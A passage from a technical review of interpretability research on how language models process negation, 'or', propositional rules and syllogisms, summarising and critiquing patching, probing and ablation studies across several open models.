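Each pair comes with two answers, here "frog" and "dog". A model gets a prompt right if it gives the correct answer a higher logit than the other. Six open models with roughly 7 billion parameters each got 92–97% of the "indeed" prompts right, but only 45–58% of the "not" prompts.

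Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" moves the preference towards the word that fits it. All six models scored between 95% and 98%. These invented logits show how a model can pass the second test and fail the first:

| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | "dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| indeed an amphibian | 16 | 10 | −6 |
| not an amphibian | 14 | 13 | −1 |

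Replacing "indeed" with "not" moves the difference by 5 in the right direction, which multiplies the odds of "dog" over "frog" by about 150. But "frog" is still ahead by 1, so the model gets the prompt wrong.

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts even the smallest shift, and some of the shift may come from "indeed" rather than "not". But the choice of answer words doesn't explain the shift. For every model, fewer than 1 in 500 trials with randomly chosen answer words produced an average shift as large as the real one. Results were also similar when averaged over several correct and incorrect answers per prompt, with 53–64% accuracy on "not" and sensitivity of at least 97%.

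### Suppression and construction

In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each favour "Italy", and a model can simply add up their effects. "Not" favours no answer by itself, so the model has to combine it with the phrase it negates. For a prompt about substances that are not gases, Zhou and colleagues consider two ways of doing this:

- **Suppression:** the model promotes words for substances in general and then lowers the ones related to "gas".
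- **Construction:** the model builds a representation of "not gas" that itself promotes solids and liquids.

Earlier interpretability work gave some support to the suppression explanation. For instance, the name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the score of whatever word they attend to.

### From "not" to the answer in Llama-3.1-8B

Zhou and colleagues first used a linear probe to find the layer at which information about "not" reaches the negated phrase. At the last token of that phrase, the probe distinguished "not" prompts from "indeed" prompts almost perfectly by layer 4 of 32. The phrase is the same in both prompts, so attention heads must have copied the information to that token.

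To find the next step, they switched off attention in a few layers at a time by letting the last token attend only to itself and the first token. They chose this restriction because heads with nothing to copy tend to attend to the first token, which carries no useful information. On these prompts the last token already gives those two positions 64–80% of its attention, so the change should be fairly small.

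Switching off attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on "not". Patching in attention outputs from the "indeed" prompt also hurt performance most in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes on the instruction-tuned version of this model begin to work on negated statements at a similar depth.

Zhou and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the attention outputs at the last token. The outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for places not near the ocean. To count such cases, the team used another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to label the ten most promoted words in each of layers 10 to 18. It labeled at least one of these words as related to "not Y" for over 80% of the prompts, and at least one of the most suppressed words as related to Y for over 30%. Both counts peaked at layer 14.

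In the last step, MLP blocks in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn this signal into a higher score for the answer. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one sparse-autoencoder feature in layer 21 promotes "Windows" and ".exe". The team checked about 50 features for each of about 20 prompts and could interpret only 13, which came from 8 of the prompts.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that Llama uses both methods and relies more on construction, but the figures of 80% and 30% only weakly support that ranking. The labelling model had 90 promoted words to search for each prompt, and one match was enough. A comparable figure for the "indeed" prompts would show how often such words turn up anyway, but Zhou and colleagues don't give one. The labelling rules also accepted any category incompatible with Y, so a head that promoted animals of every kind could count as evidence for "not an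 amphibian". Words related to Y are a narrower target. The peak at layer 14 agrees with the interventions, which is better evidence that something relevant happens there.

The prompts also contain only explicit negation words such as "not" and "cannot". Llama may process "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody" in another way.

### Late attention and the shortcut to "frog"

Switching off attention around layer 17 made Llama more accurate, unlike at layer 14, where it lowered accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried switching off all attention from a given layer onward. The table shows the best result for each model.

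| Model | Accuracy on "not" | With late attention off | First layer switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

They attribute the gains to *shortcut heads*, which promote words that often occur near the negated phrase, such as "frog" near "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not". With attention in the late layers turned off, accuracy on the "indeed" prompts was close to normal, so the models hardly need that attention for questions without negation.

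The intervention removes only about a third of the errors in Llama, and even that figure is slightly inflated because the best layer was chosen using the same prompts on which the result is reported. Switching off whole layers also doesn't show which heads within them are responsible.

The bias seems to form early in pre-training. Across OLMo-2 checkpoints, accuracy on "not" fell steeply, then recovered and levelled off, although the model was sensitive to "not" from an early stage. A model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50%, so even with final scores near 50%, OLMo-2 is probably biased towards the wrong answer on some prompts.

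### A second explanation for the failures

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and the same questions without "not". When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these repeats may not be failures to process "not", because people rarely ask such questions and a model could reasonably take the word for a typing error. The questions were checked for grammar and clarity but deliberately not for whether they sounded natural.

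The team ran most of its interventions on Gemma 3-12B, an open Google model, and found a route similar to the one in Llama. Information about "not" first reached the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of"), mainly in layers 8 to 11, and then reached the end of the prompt in layers 22 to 25. There it shifted the activations in much the same direction whatever the question was. When the team subtracted the average direction at layer 24, Gemma returned to its original answer in 42% of cases, up from 5%.

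The same subtraction at layer 24 had no effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a separate test on factual questions, the subtraction at layer 14 closed 21% of the gap between the negated and plain prompts. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the critical attention occurs at that depth in the base model.

After the signal arrives, Yoon and colleagues describe three changes in Gemma:

- Some heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
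- Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and support city names in general.
- Certain MLP neurons promote a favourite answer of the right kind, such as "Paris".

A model's favourite answer depends little on which answer the question rules out. If "Paris" is the favourite for capitals, "What is not the capital of France?" is the hard case because it rules out Paris. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the favourite was also the original answer.

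The model seems to lower "Madrid" and fall back on a default rather than construct "any city but Madrid". Even the neurons that promote alternatives work largely by suppression. Doubling the change that "not" causes in 256 of them lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.3 and that of the alternative by 1.1. The 80% figure for construction in Llama is also open to doubt, because heads like those that support city names in general could supply many of the words that the labelling model accepted. But a model may handle the two sets of questions differently, since "not a gas" leaves only a few possibilities while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands.

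Yoon and colleagues also explain the failures differently, arguing that the correction is sometimes too weak and that no separate mechanism needs to override it. In successful cases, the attention that head 31.13 paid to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9%. In failures it fell only from 38% to 17%. Doubling the neurons' changes made Gemma abandon the repeated answer in 41% of failures. Models also repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, which suggests that strongly supported answers are harder to overturn. However, a direct test did not back this up. The attention paths from words like "Spain" did not give the original answer more support in failures than in successes in any of the four models examined.

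Both explanations fit the invented logits above, where "frog" stays ahead by 1. Late heads may have added 2 to "frog", or "not" may have shifted the preference by only 5 when a shift of more than 6 was needed. Both could also happen together. Switching off late attention on Yoon's questions would show how many of those failures depend on shortcut heads.

### Individual heads in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for individual heads in GPT-2 small. They made 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, and scored how likely the same target word was after each version:

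score = log P(target | affirmative) − log P(target | negated)

Patching activations from the affirmative sentence into the negated one had the largest effects in layers 4 to 6 of 12, especially from heads 5.11 and 4.4. Removing the most influential heads raised the score for "can't", "cannot", "does not", "doesn't" and "never". Removing random heads made little difference.

It's less clear what these heads do, because the score is hard to interpret. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure to respond to negation. But if the target is "France", a model that handles "not" correctly should assign it a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", which gives a positive score. On this reading, the 100% failure rate reported for the template about capitals would be a perfect result.

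Patching the chosen heads also unexpectedly raised the average score for sentences about abilities, which the team used to find the heads, from about 1. Replacing everything at the last token with its affirmative version would make the two runs identical and bring the score to zero, so patching heads that carry the difference should lower the score. The chosen heads evidently respond to negation, but they may partly offset its effect on the target word.

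Al Mofael and colleagues then tested eight of the heads on a second dataset, xNot360. This time removing them lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting their affirmative activations raised it to 0.764. The team suggests that the heads behave differently in natural text than in its own templates. However, the changes are less than 1% of the score, and xNot360 is not natural text. Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023) built it from templates in *A negation detection assessment of GPTs*. In half of its 360 pairs, the second sentence does not negate the first, so a score that treats every pair as an affirmation and its negation means little. Conditionals such as "If Bob is hungry, he eats" and "If Bob is not hungry, he does not eat" look like opposites, but both are true if Bob is hungry and eats.

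### Which words "not" applies to

In the prompts about amphibians, "not" stands right before the phrase it negates. In ordinary sentences, a model must also work out the *scope* of "not", which is the part of the sentence that "not" applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether a single vector could make a model find the negation word or its scope. They extracted the vectors from prompts with ten worked examples and inserted them into prompts with none. Vectors for finding the negation word succeeded in about 90% of cases in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B, counting only sentences that the model got right with the examples. Vectors for scope succeeded in 0–50%. The models may lack a reusable representation of scope,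 or a single vector may be a poor way to trigger a long answer, since a scope usually runs to several words.

Negating or forbidding a concept also leaves traces of it in the activations. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept the model has been told to suppress is harder to recover from activations than one the text directly mentions, but far easier than one that is absent. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found that a forbidden concept becomes more accessible immediately after an instruction not to mention it, and that longer distracting text strengthens the effect. A few middle-layer heads amplified the forbidden word while early layers suppressed it. "Do not mention X" is a different task from naming something that isn't X, but in both cases some components promote the word the prompt rules out.

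### Repeated options joined by "or"

"A or B or C or A" has the same truth table as "A or B or C", so the second A is redundant. "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France" sounds odd on its own, but it sounds better if the listener already knows that she will study physics in France or Spain, or maths in Germany or France. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) used such sentences in *France or Spain or Germany or France* to study how people and models handle "or".

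They first had people fill in the last word of the list. After a context that gave each pair of options its own circumstances, 72% repeated the first option, compared with 28% after a control sentence that listed the places and mentioned one of them twice. Most of the 12 language models they tested showed the same contrast, though models with fewer than 400 million parameters did worse.

Next they used activation patching to test whether a model represents the two mentions of "France" differently. The text introduced the physics and math options, repeated the list of countries without the subjects, and ended with "She will go to France". That last "France" could refer to either subject. When the researchers replaced its activation with the one from the first "France" in the repeated list, the model became more likely to continue with "for physics". The activation from the second "France"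 made "for math" more likely. Since the word was the same each time, the activations must have carried information about its context. The effect appeared across a wide range of models.

Boguraev and colleagues looked at *induction heads* to explain how a model then repeats the right word. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. After "Germany or", an induction head can find the earlier "Germany or" and copy "France". In Llama2-7B, the nine heads that earlier work had found most important for copying attended strongly to the second "France" in the context, but not in the control. The researchers measured attention but did not switch the heads off, so the evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence that each "France" is bound to its subject.

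Word order affected the models' behaviour. If the context said "France or Germany" for maths, the models could no longer copy the phrase "Germany or France" from it. The induction heads attended to "France" much less, and the models repeated it less often. People showed no significant effect of order across 326 responses, although noise in the data may have hidden one.

### The truth table of "or"

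"A or B" and "B or A" have the same truth table, so the order effect must come from something else, most likely the copying of surface patterns. The result also fits awkwardly with the semantic theory that inspired the study. Mandelkern proposed in 2024 that "p or q" says that at least one option is true and that each of them is possible:

p or q = (p ∨ q) ∧ ◇p ∧ ◇q

Here ∨ is the ordinary "or" of the truth table and ◇ means "possibly". On this theory the second "France" can add something, because going there for maths is a separate possibility from going there for physics. But order doesn't matter on this theory either. Boguraev and colleagues leave open whether models encode anything like this theory.

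Their experiments don't isolate the word "or". The control sentence removes the separate circumstances and the "or" structure together. This was deliberate, because in Mandelkern's theory that structure creates the separate possibilities. A model might bind "France" to physics and math in the same way if the text said "France and Spain for physics, and Germany and France for math". None of the tests required the model to judge whether an "or" statement was true.

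Some behavioural evidence suggests that language models can treat "or" as if it meant "and". *OrLog* (2026) compares models that reason unaided with a system that passes the logic to a separate probabilistic program. The system helped most when meeting either of two conditions was enough, and hardly helped when an item had to meet both. In the "either" cases, the models tended to reject an item that met only one condition, on the grounds that it didn't meet both. *OrLog* bases this observation on reading the models' answers and gives no error rate.

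Researchers have studied "or" inside rules in logic puzzles. To intervene on it directly in other contexts, they could start with statements known to be true or false. "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" is true, and replacing "or" with "and" makes it false. Researchers could patch individual attention heads between the two versions and see which ones change whether the model's output is "true" or "false". As in the probe test suggested earlier, heads that help apply the truth table should matter only when exactly one half of the statement is true.

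## Interventions on propositional inference: from rules and facts to an answer

To follow an argument, a model must find and combine the relevant premises and interpret words like "not" and "or". Two teams traced how open models do this in short logic problems. Both found attention heads that attend to the facts late in the computation. In the simpler task, the model searches from the question to a rule and then to a fact, which differs from the order of the proof it writes.

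### Two rules, three facts and a question

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, gave models problems of this kind:

- The rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E".
- The facts are that A and D are true and B is false.
- The question asks for the truth value of C.

The prompt lists the rules, then the facts, then the question. A few worked examples show the model that it should answer with the shortest proof, here "A is true. A or B implies C; C is true." The rule about D and E is a distraction.

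| Model | Connectives tested | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | "or" | about 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | "or" | about 83% |
| Gemma-2-27B | "and" and "or" | 86% |

Mistral's 70% accuracy is for questions about the "or" rule. It got 96% right on questions about the single-premise rule. The figure for Gemma-2-27B is less certain, because an appendix to the paper describes its accuracy as nearly perfect.

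Hong and colleagues focused on the first word of the proof. To write "A", the model must already have identified the rule the question concerns and the fact that settles it. Whenever the models got an "or" question wrong, the first word was wrong, for instance "B" instead of "A".

### Four kinds of attention head

For the corrupted prompt, the team changed only the question, from C to E, so the proof should begin with "D". They patched one head at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved from "A" to "D". In Gemma-2-9B, the heads with large effects fell into four groups. The table gives one example of each, with the share of its attention that goes to the expected place. The shares exclude attention to the worked examples.

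| Kind of head | Example | Position where it acts | What it attends to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule locating | 19.11 | the variable in the question | the conclusion of the matching rule | over 85% |
| Rule moving | 23.6 | the colon before the proof | the variable in the question | about 50% |
| Fact processing | 26.12 | the colon before the proof | the sentence stating the right fact | about 60% |
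| Decision | 30.9 | the colon before the proof | the variable to write first | about 80% |

In the example, head 19.11 attends from the "C" in the question to the "C" at the end of "A or B implies C" and retrieves information about that rule. Head 23.6 copies this information to the colon, the last token before the proof. There, head 26.12 attends to "A is true". Head 30.9 then attends to "A" itself, and the model writes "A".

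Patching parts of a head supports these descriptions. Changing the question affected the answer through the query vectors of the locating, processing and decision heads, so these heads attend to different positions for different questions. For the rule-moving heads, only the value vectors mattered, so they attend to the same position regardless of the question and copy whatever information is there.

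Hong and colleagues also swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. They then patched only the key vectors at the rules, so that heads that would attend to one rule would attend to the other instead. The rule-locating heads had the largest effect, as expected. Nearly all MLP blocks had little effect in the main experiment. Mistral has the same four kinds of head at different positions in the network.

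### Are the heads enough?

The circuit in Gemma-2-9B contains 13 heads. To test whether they are sufficient, the team let these heads run normally on the original problem and held all the others at their outputs for the question about E. MLP blocks also ran normally. The paper reports the resulting logit difference as a share of the full model's. With every head held fixed, that share was −1.0, so the recovery formula given earlier becomes (share + 1) / 2:

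| Heads running normally | Gemma-2-9B: share | Gemma-2-9B: recovery | Mistral-7B: share | Mistral-7B: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | 0% | −1.00 | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0.94 | 97% | 0.98 | 99% |
| All but rule locating | −0.97 | 2% | −1.02 | −1% |
| All but rule moving | −0.40 | 30% | −0.99 | 1% |
| All but fact processing | 0.17 | 59% | −0.25 | 38% |
| All but decision | −1.11 | −6% | −0.89 | 6% |

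Hong and colleagues conclude that the circuit needs all four kinds of heads. The evidence is weakest for the fact-processing heads, since Gemma recovers more than half of the gap without them.

The choice of score may explain this. It compares "A" with "D", and a model can rank "A" higher just by detecting that the question concerns the first rule, without representing that A is true and B is false. A circuit that promoted "A" and "B" equally could score just as well, although it would often start the proof with the wrong fact.

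A separate experiment tested the choice between "A" and "B" by making A false and B true. In Mistral, patching the keys of a group that includes two fact-processing heads moved the answer about a third of the way from one variable to the other. Patching the query vector of one decision head moved it slightly less. These heads therefore respond to which fact is true. But the 97% and 99% in the table measure how well the circuit finds the right rule, and Hong and colleagues report no equivalent figure for choosing the right fact.

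### Waiting for the question

Hong and colleagues call the process lazy because the circuit becomes active mainly after the question names a variable. They argue that these models don't work out that C and E are true while reading the facts and then report the one the question asks about.

Changing the question cannot establish this by itself. The two prompts are identical until the variable in the question, so patching activations at any earlier position would have no effect, even if the model had already worked out every conclusion.

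Swapping the truth of A and B is a better test, because those prompts differ before the question. If Mistral worked out its conclusions while processing the facts, the query or value vectors at those positions should matter. Only the keys had a strong effect, which fits the idea that the facts stay at those positions until later heads retrieve them. But the team patched these vectors one at a time or in small groups, so they could have missed a computation spread over many heads.

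Hong and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a longer version of the problem. The smallest model that solved every test problem had three layers, three heads per layer and no MLP blocks. Its second layer adds a direction to the activation at the question, and the sign of that direction indicates whether the question is about the simpler chain or the one with "and" or "or".

This direction controls where the third layer's heads attend. For the simple chain, a probe can already read the first word of the proof from the activation at the question, and the heads give over 90% of their attention to that position. For the other chain, they give it less than 5% and attend to the rules and facts instead. Subtracting the direction on problems about the simple chain made the model consistently begin its proof with the right fact for the other chain. Adding it on problems about the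 other chain redirected attention to the question, but the model then usually failed to name the right fact for the simple chain.

Hong and colleagues describe the small model as less modular than the large ones and say it isn't lazy, because a partial answer is present after the second layer. But they read this partial answer where the proof begins, after the question. When the question concerned the chain with "and" or "or", their probes found the answer for the simple chain at most 32.7% of the time, about as often as guessing among the three variables in the facts would. The small model starts computing the answer in an earlier layer, relative to its depth, but there is no sign that it computes an answer for a chain the question doesn't concern.

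### The order of the proof

The same pieces of information appear in three different orders:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | rules | facts | question |
| Computation before the first word | question | rule | fact |
| Written proof | fact | rule | conclusion |

The proof's steps are in a different order from the model's computation. The proof begins with the fact "A is true", but in the circuit, the model first finds the rule and then uses it to select the fact.

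The proof could still be faithful in another sense, because it names the rule and the fact that the circuit used. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral also do some of the work while writing the proof, using their rule-locating and decision heads again to find the rule when they must state it. Hong and colleagues did not trace the last step, "C is true", in the large models. The models may settle the value of C before the proof begins, or they may work it out from the rule and fact they have just written.

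Models can also find the answer in a chain of reasoning when the chain is out of order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested this by shuffling the chain's lines. On a set of graduate-level science questions, complete shuffling did not change the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1. But the models also did well on competition mathematics after every word in the chain had been scrambled, with DeepSeek-V3.1 still at 90%. Scrambling every word destroys the argument, so the models were probably picking out results from the text. The experiment shows that a model needs little order to find an answer in an existing chain, but it doesn't show the order in which the original model computed that answer.

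### Eleven kinds of expression in four models

Hong's problems contain only simple rules. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 categories of problems based on the laws of logic. De Morgan's law, for instance, says that "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B". In a one-step problem based on this law, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model has to work out whether C is true. Two-step problems combine the result with another variable. The models can solve every problem by filling in the truth values and evaluating the expression, so they never have to apply the laws themselves.

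The models must answer "True" or "False" immediately, without writing a proof. Chen and colleagues built 20,000 pairs of problems in which a small change reverses the answer, and presented each pair twice, once with the facts before the expression and once with the facts after it. They analysed only the pairs in which a model got both the original and the changed problem right.

| Model | Facts first: accuracy | Facts first: both right | Expression first: accuracy | Expression first: both right |
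|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | 60.3% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

This restriction makes patching easier to interpret, because the model's answer changes between the two prompts. It also means that the results cover only correct answers and don't show how the models go wrong. Many of the pairs in the Llama and Mistral samples could even be lucky guesses, since random answers would be right on both members of a pair 25% of the time.

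### Facts, expression, question

Chen and colleagues first ablated each part of the prompt, one layer at a time, by replacing the outputs at its tokens with an average over the whole prompt. Ablating the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the question in late layers. These stages overlap, and Chen and colleagues make a claim only about their relative order, which was the same in all four models and for both one-step and two-step problems.

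The order of the three stages doesn't simply copy the layout of the prompt, as it would if the model just processed the text from left to right. When the prompt put the expression before the facts, the facts still came first in the layers. The three stages moved closer together but kept their order.

Part of it may still follow from the transformer's design, because anything computed at the facts has to reach the final token through a later attention layer. This holds whichever part of the prompt comes first, so the control can't rule out this explanation. The expression's position between the other two is more informative.

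The stages can be reconciled with Hong's circuit, which runs from question to rule to fact, because the two studies measure different things. Ablation shows at what depth the processing at each part of the text is necessary, while Hong's patches show what determines where a head attends next. A model can encode "A is true" in its early layers and retrieve it much later, once it has identified A as the relevant fact.

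Chen and colleagues found signs of such late lookups. Some heads in the middle and late layers attend from the expression or the question back to the words "True" and "False" in the facts. Patching those words in late layers also had a larger effect on harder kinds of problem (the average correlation between difficulty and effect was 0.45). They suggest that models keep returning to the facts when they can't compress everything they need into a single forward route.

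The team divided the important heads into three roles: marking the boundaries between parts of the prompt, moving information within a part, and retrieving facts. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, ablating the top 64 fact-retrieval heads reduced the probability gap between the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while ablating random heads from outside the three groups slightly increased it. This comparison makes the roles look better supported than they are, because the team had already picked the heads in all three groups for their large effects. The roles were harder to separate in the other model families. Llama's accuracy fell to about the same level whichever group the team removed, and Mistral's performance dropped sharply even when the team ablated random heads.

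### Information at the end of each part

When single tokens were patched, the effects were concentrated at the last token of each part of the prompt. With the facts first, the truth value at the end of a fact mattered most in early layers, the last token of the expression in middle layers, and the last token of the question in late layers. As in the experiments on "so" and "yet", the early and late results are almost guaranteed, because the prompts differ at a truth value and the model produces its answer at the last token.

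The last token of the expression, in the middle of the route, comes before the question, yet patching it changes the answer. Since only a fact differs between the prompts, that token must carry information about the fact, and it may already hold the truth value of C. If it does, the model has computed C without waiting for the question. The two results are compatible if models delay only when the computation depends on the question. Hong's prompts contain two rules, and only the question determines which one is needed, whereas most of the computation in a problem with one expression can start straight away. Adding a second, irrelevant expression to Chen's prompts would test this.

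When the expression comes before the facts, this early evaluation is impossible because the expression's tokens can't draw on later facts, so patching those tokens has exactly zero effect. In the middle layers, the patching effect instead shifts from the truth values to tokens that refer to the variables, as if the model were attaching "True" to "A". The paper calls this step universal, but its measurements show a clear shift in Qwen3, a weaker one in Llama and almost none in Mistral.

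### Why operator tokens appeared not to matter

Patching the tokens for "and", "or" and "not" had almost no effect in Chen's experiments. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models barely encode the connectives, or that they don't use them.

The experiment can't show this, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts in a pair, and in 19,808 of the 20,000 pairs that is only a fact. (The other 192 use expressions such as "A or not A", which no change of fact can make false, so the team replaced the expression.) The near-zero effect therefore shows only that the changed fact doesn't reach the answer through the operator's position.

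Testing how a model handles a connective requires prompts that differ in that connective, and Hong and colleagues built such prompts for Gemma-2-27B. When A is true and B is false, the shortest proof starts with "A" if the rule is "A or B implies C", because one true premise establishes C, and with "B" if the rule is "A and B implies C", because one false premise leaves C undetermined. The team swapped "and" and "or" and patched the attention heads' outputs from the question onwards. Two heads, 23.13 and 23.31, strongly affected the choice between "A" and "B". Both attend to "and" or "or" in the relevant rule, and they have the strongest direct influence on the model's decision heads.

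Hong and colleagues say the 9B model doesn't seem to have such heads. But they studied that model only on problems with "or" and never switched the connective, so they would have had trouble finding any such heads.

The 27B result is the most direct evidence so far that a large model uses a connective's logical meaning in an inference, though it covers only half of the truth table. The team left out problems where A and B are both true or both false, because these can have more than one shortest proof. In those cases, heads that apply the truth table should not change the value of C. The two heads might instead follow a simpler rule, such as "cite a true fact after 'or' and a false one after 'and'".

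The three-layer model appears to do something like this in its first two layers. A probe trained to identify the correct fact from the second layer's activations always selected a true variable for "or" and a false one for "and", whether or not that variable belonged to the relevant rule. Another probe identified the connective with over 98% accuracy. When the team replaced the second layer's activation with one from the same problem with the other connective, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 71%, so the model uses the connective as well as encoding it.

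Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a model interprets connectives. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests much stronger models on problems with up to seven inferences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 88.8%, compared with an average of 73.0% for 18 people. In a separate comparison of six models, replacing some of the simple rules with rules of the form "if p and q, then r" changed accuracy by only about one point. But these problems also supply both p and q as premises, so a model that read "and" as "or" would reach the same conclusion.

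### Premise order and accuracy

The order of the premises doesn't affect whether an argument is valid, but it can affect whether a model answers correctly. In Chen's experiments, putting the expression before the facts lowered the accuracy of both Qwen3 models by about 13 points, possibly because they could no longer evaluate the expression as they processed it. But Llama's accuracy fell by less than 4 points, and Mistral's rose slightly.

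*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study, from 2024, that found larger effects. Performance dropped by over 30% when the premises didn't follow the order of the steps in the proof. The best order varies by model. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on drawing conclusions from generalisations that allow exceptions. Putting the more specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B from 0% to about 80% on one type of inference, but made GPT-4 Turbo worse. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used questions that tend to lead people into fallacies, and most of the models tested committed significantly fewer of them when the order of the premises was reversed.

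In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models a series of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. The statements were already in random order, so this compares one shuffle with another. It doesn't establish that order no longer matters much, because it doesn't test whether a model does better when the statements follow the line from front to back.

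Wording had a larger effect. Rewriting every statement in the opposite direction ("Bob is behind Amy") lowered accuracy by another 9 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11 for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting. Written reasoning removed most of the errors. With up to 1,024 people in the line, GPT-5.4 was right about 80% of the time without reasoning and over 99% at its highest reasoning setting, in both wordings.

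A model that copes well with reordering doesn't necessarily ignore order. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters problems such as "F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, what is G(F(3))?", mixed with irrelevant equations. Each problem appeared in the same 50 orders. Tao averaged the activations over the prompt and measured how far apart the orders were, relative to the variation between problems in the same order:

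separation = variance between the averages for each order / variance within each order

The more accurate models had higher separation, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three variants of the task. They should have had lower separation if good models turned every version of a problem into the same internal summary. The last correlation, for three-step problems, was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size. The measure may also reflect superficial differences in where numbers appear, and Tao did not intervene on the activations. Still, the result fits a model that keeps each premise at its own position and looks it up when needed, as Hong's circuit does.

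## Interventions on syllogisms: validity and plausibility

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that relate three groups, for example "All labradors are dogs. All dogs are canines. So all labradors are canines." The rule-and-fact problems in the previous section were about letters, so their conclusions were neither plausible nor implausible. Syllogisms can contain ordinary words, so a model may judge the argument by how plausible its conclusion is. Psychologists have found the same *content effect* in people, who often accept an invalid syllogism when they believe its conclusion. One team traced how a small model completes syllogisms, and two other teams steered larger models to see how validity and plausibility interact.

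### From "All A are B" to C

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 medium prompts like "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with letters drawn at random. The model succeeded if it gave C a higher logit than B, which it did in 67% of cases. To corrupt a prompt, they replaced the second B with a new letter, so that nothing linked A to C. They also used a set of prompts with every letter changed to help trace how attention heads carry particular letters to the end of the prompt.

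They describe four steps:

1. **Repetition.** The prompt ends in "A are", and the first premise contains "A are B". Heads such as 9.9 and 12.1 attend from the last token to that B and copy it, so the model leans towards B from about layer 10.
2. **Detection.** At the second B, four induction heads in layers 5 to 7 attend to the token after the first B. This registers that the letter has occurred before.
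3. **Suppression.** At C, head 11.10 attends back to the second B and writes a signal that lowers B's score.
4. **Delivery.** Heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 copy information from C to the last token, and head 19.1 suppresses B further. From about layer 14, the preference moves towards C.

Evidence for suppression comes partly from the weights of head 11.10. Kim and colleagues calculated the head's effect for all 26 letters and found that attending to a letter strongly lowered that letter's score. Ablation supports the circuit as a whole. Removing the circuit's heads reduced the logit difference between C and B, and keeping them while ablating all the other heads restored it completely. Both results held when they replaced the letters with numbers or "All ... are" with "Each ... is".

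### Inference or a copying rule

A model could get C right without representing what "all" means, by finding the repeated letter, suppressing it and copying the one that is left. The name-prediction circuit works similarly, suppressing the repeated "John" and predicting "Mary". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that most of that circuit's components also belong to a circuit for naming the colour of an object in a list, so such components can serve several tasks.

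Kim and colleagues' patching can't show whether a model uses the copying rule or makes an inference, because replacing the second B removes both the logical link and the repetition. A synonym would keep the link without the repetition, as in "All A are doctors. All physicians are C." Changing one quantifier would make the inference invalid while keeping the repetition. In "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are", B still occurs twice and C still comes last, but the premises no longer imply that all A are C. A model that uses the copying rule should still answer C.

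The team tested only valid forms, 15 in all, but the results are still useful. The table groups the forms by the order of the terms in their premises.

| Order of terms | Example of premises | Accuracy of each form |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C | All A are B. All B are C. | 67%, 59%, 43%, 18% |
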